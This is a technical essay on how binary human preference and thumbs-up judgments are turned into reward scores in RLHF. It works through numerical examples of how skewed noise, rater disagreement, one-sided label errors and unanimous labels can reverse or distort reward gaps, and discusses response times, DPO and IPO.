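# Binary Human Judgments in Reward Learning: Skewed Noise, Disagreement and Distorted Reward Sizes

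## How yes-or-no judgments become reward numbers

Reward learning trains AI systems on human opinion. People judge a system's outputs, an algorithm fits numerical scores to their judgments, and further training pushes the system towards outputs with high scores. Chatbot developers use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because most people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down a formula for one. Each judgment usually records only which of two answers a person preferred, or whether they approved of a single answer. The scores are real numbers, and both their order and their size affect what the chatbot does afterwards. If the variation in human judgment is lopsided, or if the people judging want different things, the scores can rank answers wrongly or set them too far apart or too close together.

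Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to pay off a student loan early, and the chatbot drafts two answers. Answer A recommends paying it off and gives one reason. Answer B lists four considerations and recommends nothing. Four people read both, and three pick A. The training data then contain three records of A over B and one of B over A, but they don't show whether the three people strongly preferred A or could hardly tell the answers apart. A reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a number, learns from such records. The standard method would train it to score A 1.10 higher than B.

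### Two kinds of binary judgment

A binary judgment is a human evaluation that ends up as one of two values. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. In a thumbs signal, a person sees a single answer and approves or disapproves, typically by clicking an icon under it. Lambert describes both in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some interfaces collect more detail, such as a rating on an eight-point scale of how much better one answer is. But Lambert notes that developers who collected such ratings, including Anthropic in its early work, reduced them to a binary signal before training the reward model.

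Researchers began using binary judgments because they were convenient. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks by training simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors needed three to five seconds per choice. In some domains, the researchers found comparisons easier for people than numerical scores and equally useful for learning. Meta later collected over a million binary comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, mainly because the format let it cover the widest range of prompts, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

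Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested comparisons against numerical answers in seven tasks, each given to 100 workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Some workers, chosen at random, entered numbers, and the others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. For distances between cities, the converted numbers were wrong 46% of the time and the direct comparisons 17%. Advertising taglines have no right answer, so the researchers could only count how often workers contradicted each other, and the rates were nearly the same, at 31% and 29%. Judging chatbot answers is often closer to judging taglines than to estimating distances, so I would not rely on the accuracy figures. The time saving is more reliable, since comparing was faster in all seven tasks.

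Comparisons have a clearer advantage in expert work. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers evaluated AI-written legal documents by scoring them against detailed criteria and by choosing the better of two. The researchers had prompted one model to write the documents at three levels of quality. Choosing took less than half the time and recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for scoring. The test covers only quality differences created by this kind of prompting.

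Raters also use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgment, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (a 1 or a 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators who compared pairs agreed more closely. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found closer agreement with pairwise comparisons, among eight people judging captions.

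*KTO* (2024), which introduced a method for training directly on "good" and "bad" labels, describes such labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. Neither thumbs signals nor comparisons record preference strength, the size of the difference a person sees between two answers. Shah and colleagues point out that a comparison yields a single bit, while a score can take a hundred values.

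### From choices to a reward gap

Some of the lost strength comes back when many people choose, or one person chooses many times. Getting it back takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual assumption is a random utility model. Utility here means how good an answer is for a given person, on a scale where the sizes of differences carry meaning. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, start from the well-documented fact that people often choose differently when they face the same options again. A random utility model accounts for this by adding noise, with an average of zero, to each option's average utility:

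felt utility of A = u(A) + ε(A)

The person picks whichever option feels better at that moment. Noise rarely changes the choice when A is much better on average, but the choice is close to a coin toss when A is barely better. So how often the person picks A depends on how strongly they prefer it, even though no single choice records that strength. This relationship depends on the shape of the noise, which nobody can observe directly.

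Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the shape that reward learning takes for granted. If the noise in each answer's utility follows a Gumbel distribution, with the same spread for every answer, the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic distribution. (A single Gumbel curve is lopsided, but the difference between two independent ones is symmetric, and only the difference affects the choice.) The result is the Bradley-Terry model:

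P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. The logistic function σ turns this gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Only gaps enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probability, as Lambert notes. Normally distributed noise would give the older Thurstone model. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for Bradley-Terry to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics.

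To fit the rewards, training adjusts the network so as to lower a loss, which for each record is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when both answers have the same reward. It falls towards zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead, and it grows without limit as the rejected one does. In the loan example three records push the gap up and one pushes it down. Write Δ for the gap and p for the win rate, the share of comparisons that A wins. The average loss is then

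−p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(Δ))

and its slope in Δ is σ(Δ) − p. The loss is therefore smallest where σ(Δ) = p, the point at which the model's predicted win rate equals the observed one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image-generating systems, describes reward training in just these terms. Solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln(p/(1 − p))

which is the log-odds of the win rate. Three votes out of four give ln 3, or 1.10. A win rate of 90% gives 2.20, and 99% gives 4.60. The scale stretches towards the end: the step from 90% to 99% adds more than twice as much reward as the step from 75% to 90%, and a unanimous verdict has no finite log-odds at all.

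The network estimates these figures from the text of the answers instead of computing them separately for each pair. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer in a typical training set appears in only one comparison, so the network must generalise from answers it has seen to answers it has not. With enough data and flexibility, it would learn the log-odds for an isolated pair. When a prompt has many answers, the reward gaps must also be consistent with each other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under the same ideal conditions, the rewards then follow the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate.

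There is a further catch, which concerns the unit. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that binary choices reveal only the reward gap divided by the scale of the noise. Double both and every win rate stays where it was. *MixDPO* (2026) expresses the same dependence through what one may call choice sharpness, the β in

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β·Δ)

A person with a high β nearly always picks the answer that is better for them, while one with a low β chooses inconsistently even when the difference is large. Existing methods typically use a single β for every annotator and every prompt. A 75% win rate may therefore come from a small difference and a high β or from a large difference and a low β, but the fitted gap is 1.10 in both cases.

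A thumbs signal becomes a score in the same way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with both pairwise comparisons and thumbs signals. Meta used the Bradley-Terry loss for pairs. For thumbs-ups and similar signals, it trained a network that gives each reply a score s and predicts that the user will give the signal with probability σ(s). The loss is −ln σ(s) if the user gave the signal and −ln(1 − σ(s)) if not. The fitted score is then the log-odds of the approval rate, so a reply that 75% of users approve of would score 1.10. Unlike a reward from pairs, this score has a natural zero, at 50% approval.

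The log-odds of real approval rates can be far from zero. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward from the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, which corresponds to log-odds of −6.9. The researchers over-represented loved messages so that they made up 10% of the million training examples. In principle, this raises every reply's log-odds by about 4.7 and leaves the differences between replies unchanged.

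### Why the size of a reward matters

Once the reward model exists, it stands in for the human judges. Further training changes the chatbot's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it gives different answers, so as to raise the average reward. A penalty for moving away from the chatbot's starting behaviour holds it back. Halpern and colleagues give the policy that strikes the best balance, for a fixed prompt:

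π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(κ r(y))

The starting probability of answer y is π_base(y), and π(y) is its probability after training. The tilt strength κ sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. For two answers the formula comes down to a ratio:

π(A)/π(B) = [π_base(A)/π_base(B)]·exp(κΔ)

Suppose the untrained chatbot gives A and B equally often. How often it gives A afterwards, out of the times it gives one of the two, depends on the gap and on κ:

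| Win rate of A | Reward gap | Share of A after training, κ = 1 | Share of A after training, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 99.99% |

At κ = 1 the chatbot gives the two answers in the same proportion as the vote, but at κ = 2 a three-to-one vote leads it to give the favored answer nine times as often as the other. An error in the gap can have the same effect. Estimating a gap at 2.20 when it should be 1.10 doubles the effective κ for that pair.

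Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, because it is used to identify the better response. This is true for a system that drafts several answers and shows the one with the highest reward, since stretching the scale never changes which answer ranks first. But the policy above turns each gap into a multiplier, so the size of the gaps also matters. Halpern and colleagues warn that with a large κ, even a small gap can shift a lot of probability.

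Many developers skip the reward model, for example by using direct preference optimization (DPO). Raheja and Pochhi (2026) show in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO rearranges the policy formula so that (1/κ)·ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) replaces the reward. It then minimises the same Bradley-Terry loss directly on the chatbot's probabilities.

### What "noise" can mean, and what can go wrong

Writers on reward learning use "noise" for at least three different things. Skewed noise is random variation in felt utility with an asymmetric distribution, so its mean and median differ. One of the four readers might find the blunt Answer A slightly better than B on most days, but infuriating on a rare bad day. Her median feeling would then favour A, while her average may favour B. She makes no mistakes, because each day she picks the answer that feels better.

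One-sided label errors occur when the recorded label contradicts the person's actual verdict more often in one direction than in the other. The Love reactions are an example. Han and colleagues label every message without a heart as 0, including messages that delighted users who never thought of pressing the icon. Users presumably leave hearts by accident much less often. Label errors can also be evenly balanced. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which favours neither clip.

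Disagreement involves no error. The reader who picked B may have an unsteady income and a real need for the considerations that A leaves out. Halpern and colleagues object that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy measurements of one shared truth. Noise and disagreement are easy to conflate because the same formula covers both. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list misperception, passing changes of taste and lasting differences between people as equally legitimate interpretations of the random term. A's win rate is 75% whether every reader picks A three times in four, or three readers always pick A and a fourth always picks B.

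A learned reward is judged against utility averaged over moments and people. A reversal occurs when the reward ranks two answers in the opposite order to their average utility. Even when the order is right, the reward gap can be larger than the average utility gap (exaggeration) or smaller (compression). Binary judgments don't set a unit for reward, so exaggeration and compression are meaningful only once rewards and utilities share a scale, which in practice means comparing one pair of answers with another. Suppose two answers about train times differ by one unit of average utility, as do two poems. Raters choose between the train answers with a sharpness of 3 and between the poems with a sharpness of 1, so the win rates are 95% and 73%, and the fitted reward gaps are 3 and 1. The reward model exaggerates the difference between the train answers threefold if the poems set the scale, or compresses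 the difference between the poems to a third if the train answers set it.

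## Choice theory: when skewed noise reverses a preference

A reader who likes Answer A on most days but finds it infuriating on a rare bad day will usually vote for A, even if Answer B is better for her on average. Her vote depends on D, the utility she feels from A minus the utility she feels from B at the moment she chooses. She picks A whenever D is positive, so A's win rate is the probability that D is positive. A win rate above one half means that the median of D is positive, but the average utility difference, u(A) − u(B), is the mean of D. If D is skewed, its median and mean can have opposite signs, and then most votes go to the answer with the lower average utility.

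If D is symmetric around its mean, its median equals its mean, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the majority then always favours the option with the higher average utility. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both assume symmetry. This is a fairly weak assumption, because D is symmetric whenever the noise in the two answers is independent and follows the same distribution, as with Gumbel noise. Skew can cause problems when the two answers vary in different ways, for example when one is bland but acceptable to everyone and the other is a joke that delights some people and offends others.

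Symmetric noise also rules out majority cycles. If raters mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of the three utility differences must have a skewed distribution. But skewed noise doesn't always produce cycles, so their absence doesn't prove that the noise is symmetric.

### What choice frequencies leave open

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that an analyst cannot infer a preference between two options from choice frequencies if people sometimes choose each option and the analyst assumes only that the noise averages zero and that the distribution of D has no gaps. They do not claim the result is new, since specialists in stochastic choice already knew it. They again make it their starting point in the 2021 journal version.

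They prove it by constructing a distribution that fits the votes and has any chosen mean. In the loan example, A wins 75% of the votes, but B can still be better by one unit on average. If the 75% of moments that favour A are spread evenly over leads between 0 and 1, they contribute 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 to the average in A's favour. If the other 25% are spread evenly over leads for B between 0 and 11, they contribute 0.25 × 5.5 = 1.375 in B's favour, which puts B ahead by exactly 1. Stretching the 11 to 803 puts B ahead by 100, and a similar construction makes A better by any amount. All these distributions predict the same three-to-one vote, so collecting more votes only measures the 75% more precisely.

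A lead of 803 units is hardly realistic, and it is useful to know how much skew a reversal needs. Let m(A) be the average lead of A at the moments when people pick A, and m(B) the average lead of B when they pick B. Then

u(A) − u(B) = p·m(A) − (1 − p)·m(B)

and the majority is wrong whenever m(B)/m(A) is larger than p/(1 − p). With a 60% win rate, the minority's feelings must be more than 1.5 times as strong as the majority's. The figure is 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. So moderate skew can reverse a close vote, while a landslide is safe unless the minority cares enormously.

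Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have the same weakness. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) discusses a result by the economists Bond and Lang about surveys in which people call themselves happy or unhappy. Without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, such a survey can show that one group is happier on average only if everyone in it answers "happy" and everyone in the other group answers "unhappy". By the same reasoning, approval rates of 90% and 10% for two chatbot replies would not show which reply has the higher average utility. Bond and Lang also found that plausible skewed distributions, shaped like those of income or wealth, were enough to overturn standard findings about happiness.

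### A lottery that loses the vote

Skew can arise without strange behaviour. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show this with a person who chooses repeatedly between a lottery x, which pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing, and a sure payment y of 1. Both pay 1 on average, so the choice depends on her attitude to risk. Her utility from an amount of money w is w^α, so she avoids risk when α is below 1 and seeks it when α is above 1. Her α varies from choice to choice, with every value between 0.4 and 1.4 equally likely.

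The sure payment always has utility 1. The lottery has utility (1/20)·20^α, or 20^(α−1), so the difference is

D = 20^(α−1) − 1

This is positive when α is above 1, which happens 40% of the time. She therefore chooses y 60% of the time. The mean of D is the area under the curve between α = 0.4 and α = 1.4:

(20^0.4 − 20^(−0.6))/ln 20 − 1 = (3.314 − 0.166)/2.996 − 1 ≈ 0.05

The lottery, x, has the higher average utility, although she picks it only 40% of the time. The median of D is −0.26, at α = 0.9. She prefers y by 0.83 in her most cautious mood and x by 2.31 in her boldest. On average, y leads by 0.54 when she picks it, and x leads by 0.93 when she picks it. The ratio of these leads is 1.74, just above the 1.5 needed for x to have the higher average utility despite a 60% majority for y. An analyst who fits a Bradley-Terry model to her choices gets a reward gap of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41,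 for x over y.

However, the example depends on a choice of units. Multiplying all her utilities in a given mood by the same positive number would not change her choices in that mood, so her choices cannot show how to compare units of utility across moods. The calculation above gives one unit of money a utility of 1 in every mood. If the prize of 20 has a utility of 1 in every mood instead, the sure payment has the higher average utility, also by about 0.05. A reversal in average utility is therefore only as meaningful as the common scale used to compute the average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that averages over people likewise require one person's unit of utility to be comparable with another's.

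### Two groups of raters

Each annotator usually judges a pair only once, whereas the gambler chooses repeatedly. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) adapts the theory to surveys, in which many people each answer a question once. The spread of D then describes differences between people. The majority answer reflects the group's median D, but the paper defines the group's preference as the mean D.

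Suppose a chatbot explains a tax rule, and answer x contains a section for the self-employed that answer y lacks. Self-employed people make up 40% of the raters and gain 8 units of utility from having x instead of y. The other 60% lose 2 units, because they have to read past a section they don't need. The mean gain from x is

0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = +2.0

Let every rater choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with a choice sharpness β of 1. The self-employed pick x with probability σ(8) = 0.9997 and the others with probability σ(−2) = 0.119. The win rate of x is

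0.4 × 0.9997 + 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.471

and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.471/0.529) = −0.11. The model is exactly right about each rater, and a single reward fitted to all of them still has the wrong sign. If the untrained chatbot gives the two answers equally often and the tilt strength is 1, training leaves x with 47% of the cases. A gap of 2.0 would have given it 88%.

Whether the reversal happens depends on how consistently people choose:

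| Choice sharpness β | Win rate of x | Fitted reward gap | Gap in units of utility (divided by β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.6% | 0.18 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 55.4% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 47.1% | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 41.1% | −0.36 | −0.18 |

The true average is 2.0 in every row. Estimates from very inconsistent raters come closest to it, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. A rater who gains 8 units then shifts the win rate about four times as much as one who loses 2. Consistent raters vote the same way whether they gain 4 units or 8, so their votes barely reflect the larger gain. In this example, the learned order is wrong once β exceeds about 0.8. If training makes annotators' choices more consistent, it would therefore make the learned reward worse here. Some people will object that a minority should not prevail just because it has more to gain, which is an objection to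 using average utility as the target.

### When the label is wrong

So far every label has matched what the person felt. One-sided label errors can reverse a pair even when nobody's utility is skewed. Let p now stand for the share of raters who truly prefer x. Suppose a fraction a of the votes for x end up in the data as votes for y, and a fraction b of the votes for y end up as votes for x. The recorded win rate of x is

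p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

With p = 0.6, a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the recorded rate is 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44. A true majority for x is recorded as a majority for y, and the fitted gap changes from +0.41 to −0.24. If both error rates are 0.2, the recorded rate is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, and the fitted gap is +0.24, which is too small but has the right sign. In both cases 20% of all labels are wrong, so the reversal comes from the imbalance between the two kinds of error.

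Equal error rates below one half can never reverse a pair. Setting b = a and rearranging gives

recorded rate − 1/2 = (1 − 2a)(p − 1/2)

The factor 1 − 2a is positive, so the recorded rate is on the same side of one half as the true rate, but closer to one half. Equal errors also limit the reward gap. With a = 0.2, even a unanimous preference produces a recorded rate of 80% and a gap of 1.39.

With unequal rates whose sum is below 1, x wins the recorded vote only if its true share exceeds

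(1/2 − b)/(1 − a − b)

For a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, this threshold is 69%, so any true majority for x between 50% and 69% appears as a minority. A developer who knew both rates could correct the distortion by solving the formula for p.

Randomly swapping the positions of the two answers in a pair makes one-sided errors equivalent to balanced ones, if the errors depend on position. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue this in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, which allows different error rates for votes for the first and the second answer. Suppose an interface misrecords 5% of the votes for the left-hand answer and 30% of those for the right-hand one, and 60% of raters truly prefer x. The recorded share of votes for x is 69% when x is on the left and 44% when it is on the right. If x appears equally often on each side, the overall share is 56.5%,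 the same as with a balanced error rate of 17.5%.

Shuffling doesn't correct errors that depend on the answer itself. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over the older GPT-3's regardless of quality. Such an annotator favours them on either side of the screen, so shuffling leaves a recorded rate of 44% unchanged. Social pressure can have a similar effect. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani note that people shift their survey answers towards what seems socially acceptable, and that repeating the question doesn't remove this bias.

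One-sided errors are less harmful in thumbs signals, provided they affect all replies equally. Suppose users forget to register 30% of their approvals and mistakenly click approval in 5% of the cases where they don't approve. Replies with true approval rates of 60% and 50% then get recorded rates of 44% and 37.5%, so their order stays the same. The order can change if users forget more often for one reply. If they forget half of their approvals for the better reply, its recorded rate drops to 32%, below the other reply's 37.5%.

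### What response times add

Skewed utility leaves no trace in the votes, but it may leave one in how long people take to cast them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues build on a regularity from psychology called the chronometric effect: people decide faster when the options are further apart. Let p again be the win rate of x, let F_x(t) be the share of x-voters who answer within time t, and define F_y(t) in the same way. Their Theorem 1 states that x has at least as high an average utility as y if

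F_y(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)]·F_x(t) for every t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the inequality easier to interpret. At every point in time, at least as many people must have chosen x so far as have chosen y.

The dangerous case is a minority with very strong feelings, and under the chronometric effect such a minority would answer quickly. Suppose every lead of size s takes the same time to act on, whichever option is ahead, and larger leads take less time. The people who have chosen x by a given time are then those for whom x leads by at least some amount s, and those who have chosen y are those for whom y leads by at least s. If x is never behind in the count, then

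P(D ≥ s) ≥ P(D ≤ −s) for every s

where D is now the utility of x minus that of y. Strong feelings for x are at least as common as equally strong feelings for y, at every level of strength. The mean of D is the sum of these differences over all s,

mean of D = ∫ [P(D ≥ s) − P(D ≤ −s)] ds, with s running from 0 to infinity

so it cannot be negative. The argument doesn't require the analyst to know how many seconds a given lead takes.

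Once all the choices are in, the condition becomes p ≥ 1 − p. The test can therefore confirm a majority or fail to confirm it, but it can never show that the majority is wrong. In the lottery example, the fastest fifth of the choices would all be for the lottery, because only the lottery ever leads by more than 0.83. The lottery would stay ahead until about 46% of the choices were in, and then the sure payment would overtake it. Because neither option leads throughout, the analyst wouldn't wrongly conclude that the sure payment is preferred, but wouldn't learn that the lottery is preferred either.

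Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the better option always passes the test if the noise is symmetric, but real choices pass less often. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that slightly more than 60% of the inconsistent choices in an experiment with snacks satisfied the condition. The rest may not be reversals, because a majority can be right without passing.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani surveyed 1,102 people in the UK about two road-safety policies, one of which prevented more deaths but cost more. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 70% chose the expensive policy, and a test based on response times confirmed a group preference for it. When the question described them as lives saved, 57% did, and the test did not confirm a preference in either direction. A reward model would have treated both majorities as evidence that the expensive policy had higher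 utility.

### Does the clock work for long answers?

Extensive evidence shows that people make easier choices faster, but most of it comes from short tasks. Liu and Netzer tested the effect in an online survey of about 8,000 people. They asked brief questions, such as whether someone was rather happy or rather unhappy, and then asked how strongly the person felt. People with stronger views had answered the first question faster on average in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was significant at the 1% level in 25 of them. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani had people pick the longer of two lines. Their method identified the longer line when the lengths differed by 4% or more, but at 2% people were guessing.

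Someone comparing two chatbot answers may spend a minute reading and two seconds deciding. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that separating decision time from reading time is a challenge for future work. The closest evidence on long texts is a study by Card and colleagues, cited by Benkert and colleagues, which found that journal editors took longer over a paper when its quality made the decision close. This is encouraging, but editors are experts deciding whether to accept a single paper, not people paid to compare hundreds of pairs.

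Random variation in reading speed can hide skew, although Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that independent noise in response times never makes the better option fail the test when utility noise is symmetric. If reading takes so long that the recorded times contain practically no information about the decision, the two time distributions are the same and the inequality reduces to p ≥ 1 − p. Every majority choice then passes, including the mistaken one in the lottery example. The test could therefore work on two-second choices but miss skew in two-minute ones.

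Reading time can also depend on which answer a person chooses. In the loan example, the reader with an unsteady income may read all four of B's considerations slowly because they matter to her, then choose B with a strong preference that looks weak because her vote was slow. A hurried annotator may skim both answers and pick A, the short one, without caring much, and that preference looks strong because the vote was fast. Both errors favour A, and they violate the requirement that equally strong preferences take equally long whichever answer is preferred.

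Researchers can correct for part of this. Liu and Netzer divided each person's response time by the time the same person took to state their marital status, which adjusts for people who are slow at everything but not for answers that are slow to read. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani discarded responses faster than one second and, for their statistical tests, the fastest 5% of the rest, because very fast responses may come from inattention. But a passionate minority should also appear among the fastest responses, so a cut-off strict enough to remove annotators who skim could remove the evidence of that minority too.

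Comparing strength across different pairs is harder still, because the relation between time and strength must be the same in each pair. Benkert and colleagues looked at predictions of which of two snacks a person would choose, based only on how fast that person had chosen each one over a third. About 65% were correct overall, and accuracy approached 100% as they restricted the comparison to larger differences in speed. They took this as a sign that the relation varies somewhat from pair to pair. The variation is probably greater for chatbot answers than for snacks, because the answers differ in length, difficulty and subject.

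Theorem 1 avoids comparisons across pairs, but it requires enough votes on a single pair to estimate how quickly people choose each answer. Reward-learning data typically contain one vote per pair, so reward learning with response times has to pool information from different pairs. It therefore depends on the relation between response time and preference strength being similar across pairs.

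## Statistical theory: how binary labels stretch or shrink reward gaps

A reward gap fitted to votes measures how predictable the choice is, which can differ greatly from how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of answers. The answers in the first pair are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both the same large gap, which is 4.60 at a win rate of 99%.

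The model is wrong here because it assumes every pair has the same amount of noise, so only a large utility difference can make a choice predictable. A typo matters little, but it makes the choice predictable because people hardly ever overlook it or disagree about it.

Raters can also overlook a difference that matters a lot. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with the formula

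log-odds of a vote for A = η + β·(utility difference)

where the utility difference is the one a rater would see after studying both answers carefully. The choice sharpness β now depends on how easily raters notice the difference in that particular pair, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. An even vote may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a flaw that takes ten minutes to find. Xing calls such comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Votes alone cannot separate them. Even finding out which answer is better takes a number of votes proportional to 1/β², so a difference that raters notice a tenth as well needs about a hundred times as many votes.

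### Unanimous votes have no finite gap

When every recorded vote favours A over B, a larger reward gap between them always fits the votes slightly better. This is normal in reward learning, because a pair with a single label is always unanimous.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that small samples can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, the correct reward gap is 1.39. But three raters will all pick A 51% of the time, and the best-fitting reward gap is then infinite.

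The infinite gap can also favour the worse answer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, imagine three answers with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first answer with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The first answer loses that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the third answer gets an infinitely higher reward than the first, and policy training would favour an answer whose true reward is 0.

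In practice, training stops long before any gap becomes infinite. Take a single unanimous pair whose gap starts at 0, and let gradient descent, the standard training procedure, raise the gap at a rate of 1 − σ(Δ), the steepness of the loss. After a training time t, the gap satisfies

Δ + e^Δ = 1 + t

so it is 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. Training ten times longer adds about 2.3 each time. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves a related result for linear models that can classify all their training data correctly. The model's weights grow without limit, but their direction settles on the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The stopping time therefore sets the overall size of the rewards, and the geometry of the data sets the ratios between them. A penalty on large rewards also halts the growth, but then the size depends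 on how strong a penalty the developer chose.

### Sizes borrowed from similar pairs

A reward model learns from all pairs together, though. Sun and colleagues contrast reward learning with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from competing chatbots. The site had collected 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 per chatbot, which is enough to score each one separately. In reward learning, an answer typically appears in a single comparison, so the model has to infer the size of a gap from how often similar answers win elsewhere in the data.

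Suppose answers with spelling mistakes lose 98 out of 100 comparisons, while answers with a dangerous medical error lose 80 out of 100 because some raters miss the error. A network that detects both features would learn a reward gap of 3.9 for spelling mistakes and 1.4 for the medical error. It would rank every pair correctly but penalise spelling mistakes almost three times as heavily as the medical error.

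Pooling similar pairs keeps the gaps finite only while the network relies on features that many pairs share. Once it starts to memorise individual labels, the gaps grow towards infinity, as described above. Zhu and colleagues link this to an earlier observation that a reward model's loss on new data can worsen after a single pass through the training data. As a remedy, they move the labels towards the model's own predictions after each pass, so that a pair with only one vote has little influence.

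Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss approaches the true choice probabilities as the data grow. More data would therefore help, but when those probabilities are near 0 or 1, even small errors in them can produce large errors in the reward gap. For example, a network that predicts 99.9% when the truth is 99% overestimates the probability by 0.9 percentage points and the reward gap by 2.3.

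### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used the problem of unanimous labels to argue against DPO. In the policy formula, an infinite reward gap reduces the losing answer's probability to zero at any tilt strength, so the penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour has no effect. They think a separate reward model gives some protection because its reward gaps stay finite in practice. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection, although developers can still stop its training early.

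They proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the win rate itself where DPO uses its log-odds. For an isolated pair, the implied reward gap is then

Δ = p − 1/2

A win rate of 75% gives a gap of 0.25, 99% gives 0.49, and a unanimous vote gives 0.5. The penalty keeps working because the gap is bounded. With one label per pair, every pair gets the same target gap of 0.5. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes how this uniform target strengthens the training signal for pairs with a small true difference and weakens it for pairs with a large one. IPO limits the gaps but does not measure importance, so the typo and the medical error would still get the same reward gap.

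Later experiments partly supported the proposal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method. The IPO models stayed closer to their starting behaviour and deteriorated less. Their quality still tended to rise and then fall as the penalty weakened, although the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

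In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods the same way and found that many reported advantages disappeared. An AI judge preferred the IPO model's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 91.4% of the time, and the DPO model's 91.2% of the time. Careful tuning apparently gives DPO most of the benefit of a bounded gap, at least on these tests.

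### Compression when raters differ

Suppose half of the raters gain 4 units of utility from A and the other half don't care. The average utility gap is 2. With a choice sharpness of 1, the enthusiasts pick A with probability σ(4) = 0.982 and the others with probability 0.5. The win rate is 0.741, and the fitted gap is

ln(0.741/0.259) = 1.05

or about half the true average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain where the error comes from. Fitting one reward to everyone treats the average choice probability, here 0.741, as if it were the choice probability at the average gap, which is σ(2) = 0.881. They also prove that a mixture of different Bradley-Terry raters does not in general follow a Bradley-Terry model.

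The compression gets worse as the enthusiasts care more. If they gain 40 units, the average gap is 20, but half the votes are still coin tosses. The win rate can't exceed 75%, so the fitted gap can't exceed 1.10.

If no rater prefers B to A, differences between raters always shrink the fitted gap below the average gap, because the logistic curve flattens as gaps grow. A minority that strongly prefers B can instead push the fitted gap above the average. For example, if 90% of raters gain 1 unit from A and 10% lose 4, the average gap is 0.5 but the fitted gap is 0.66.

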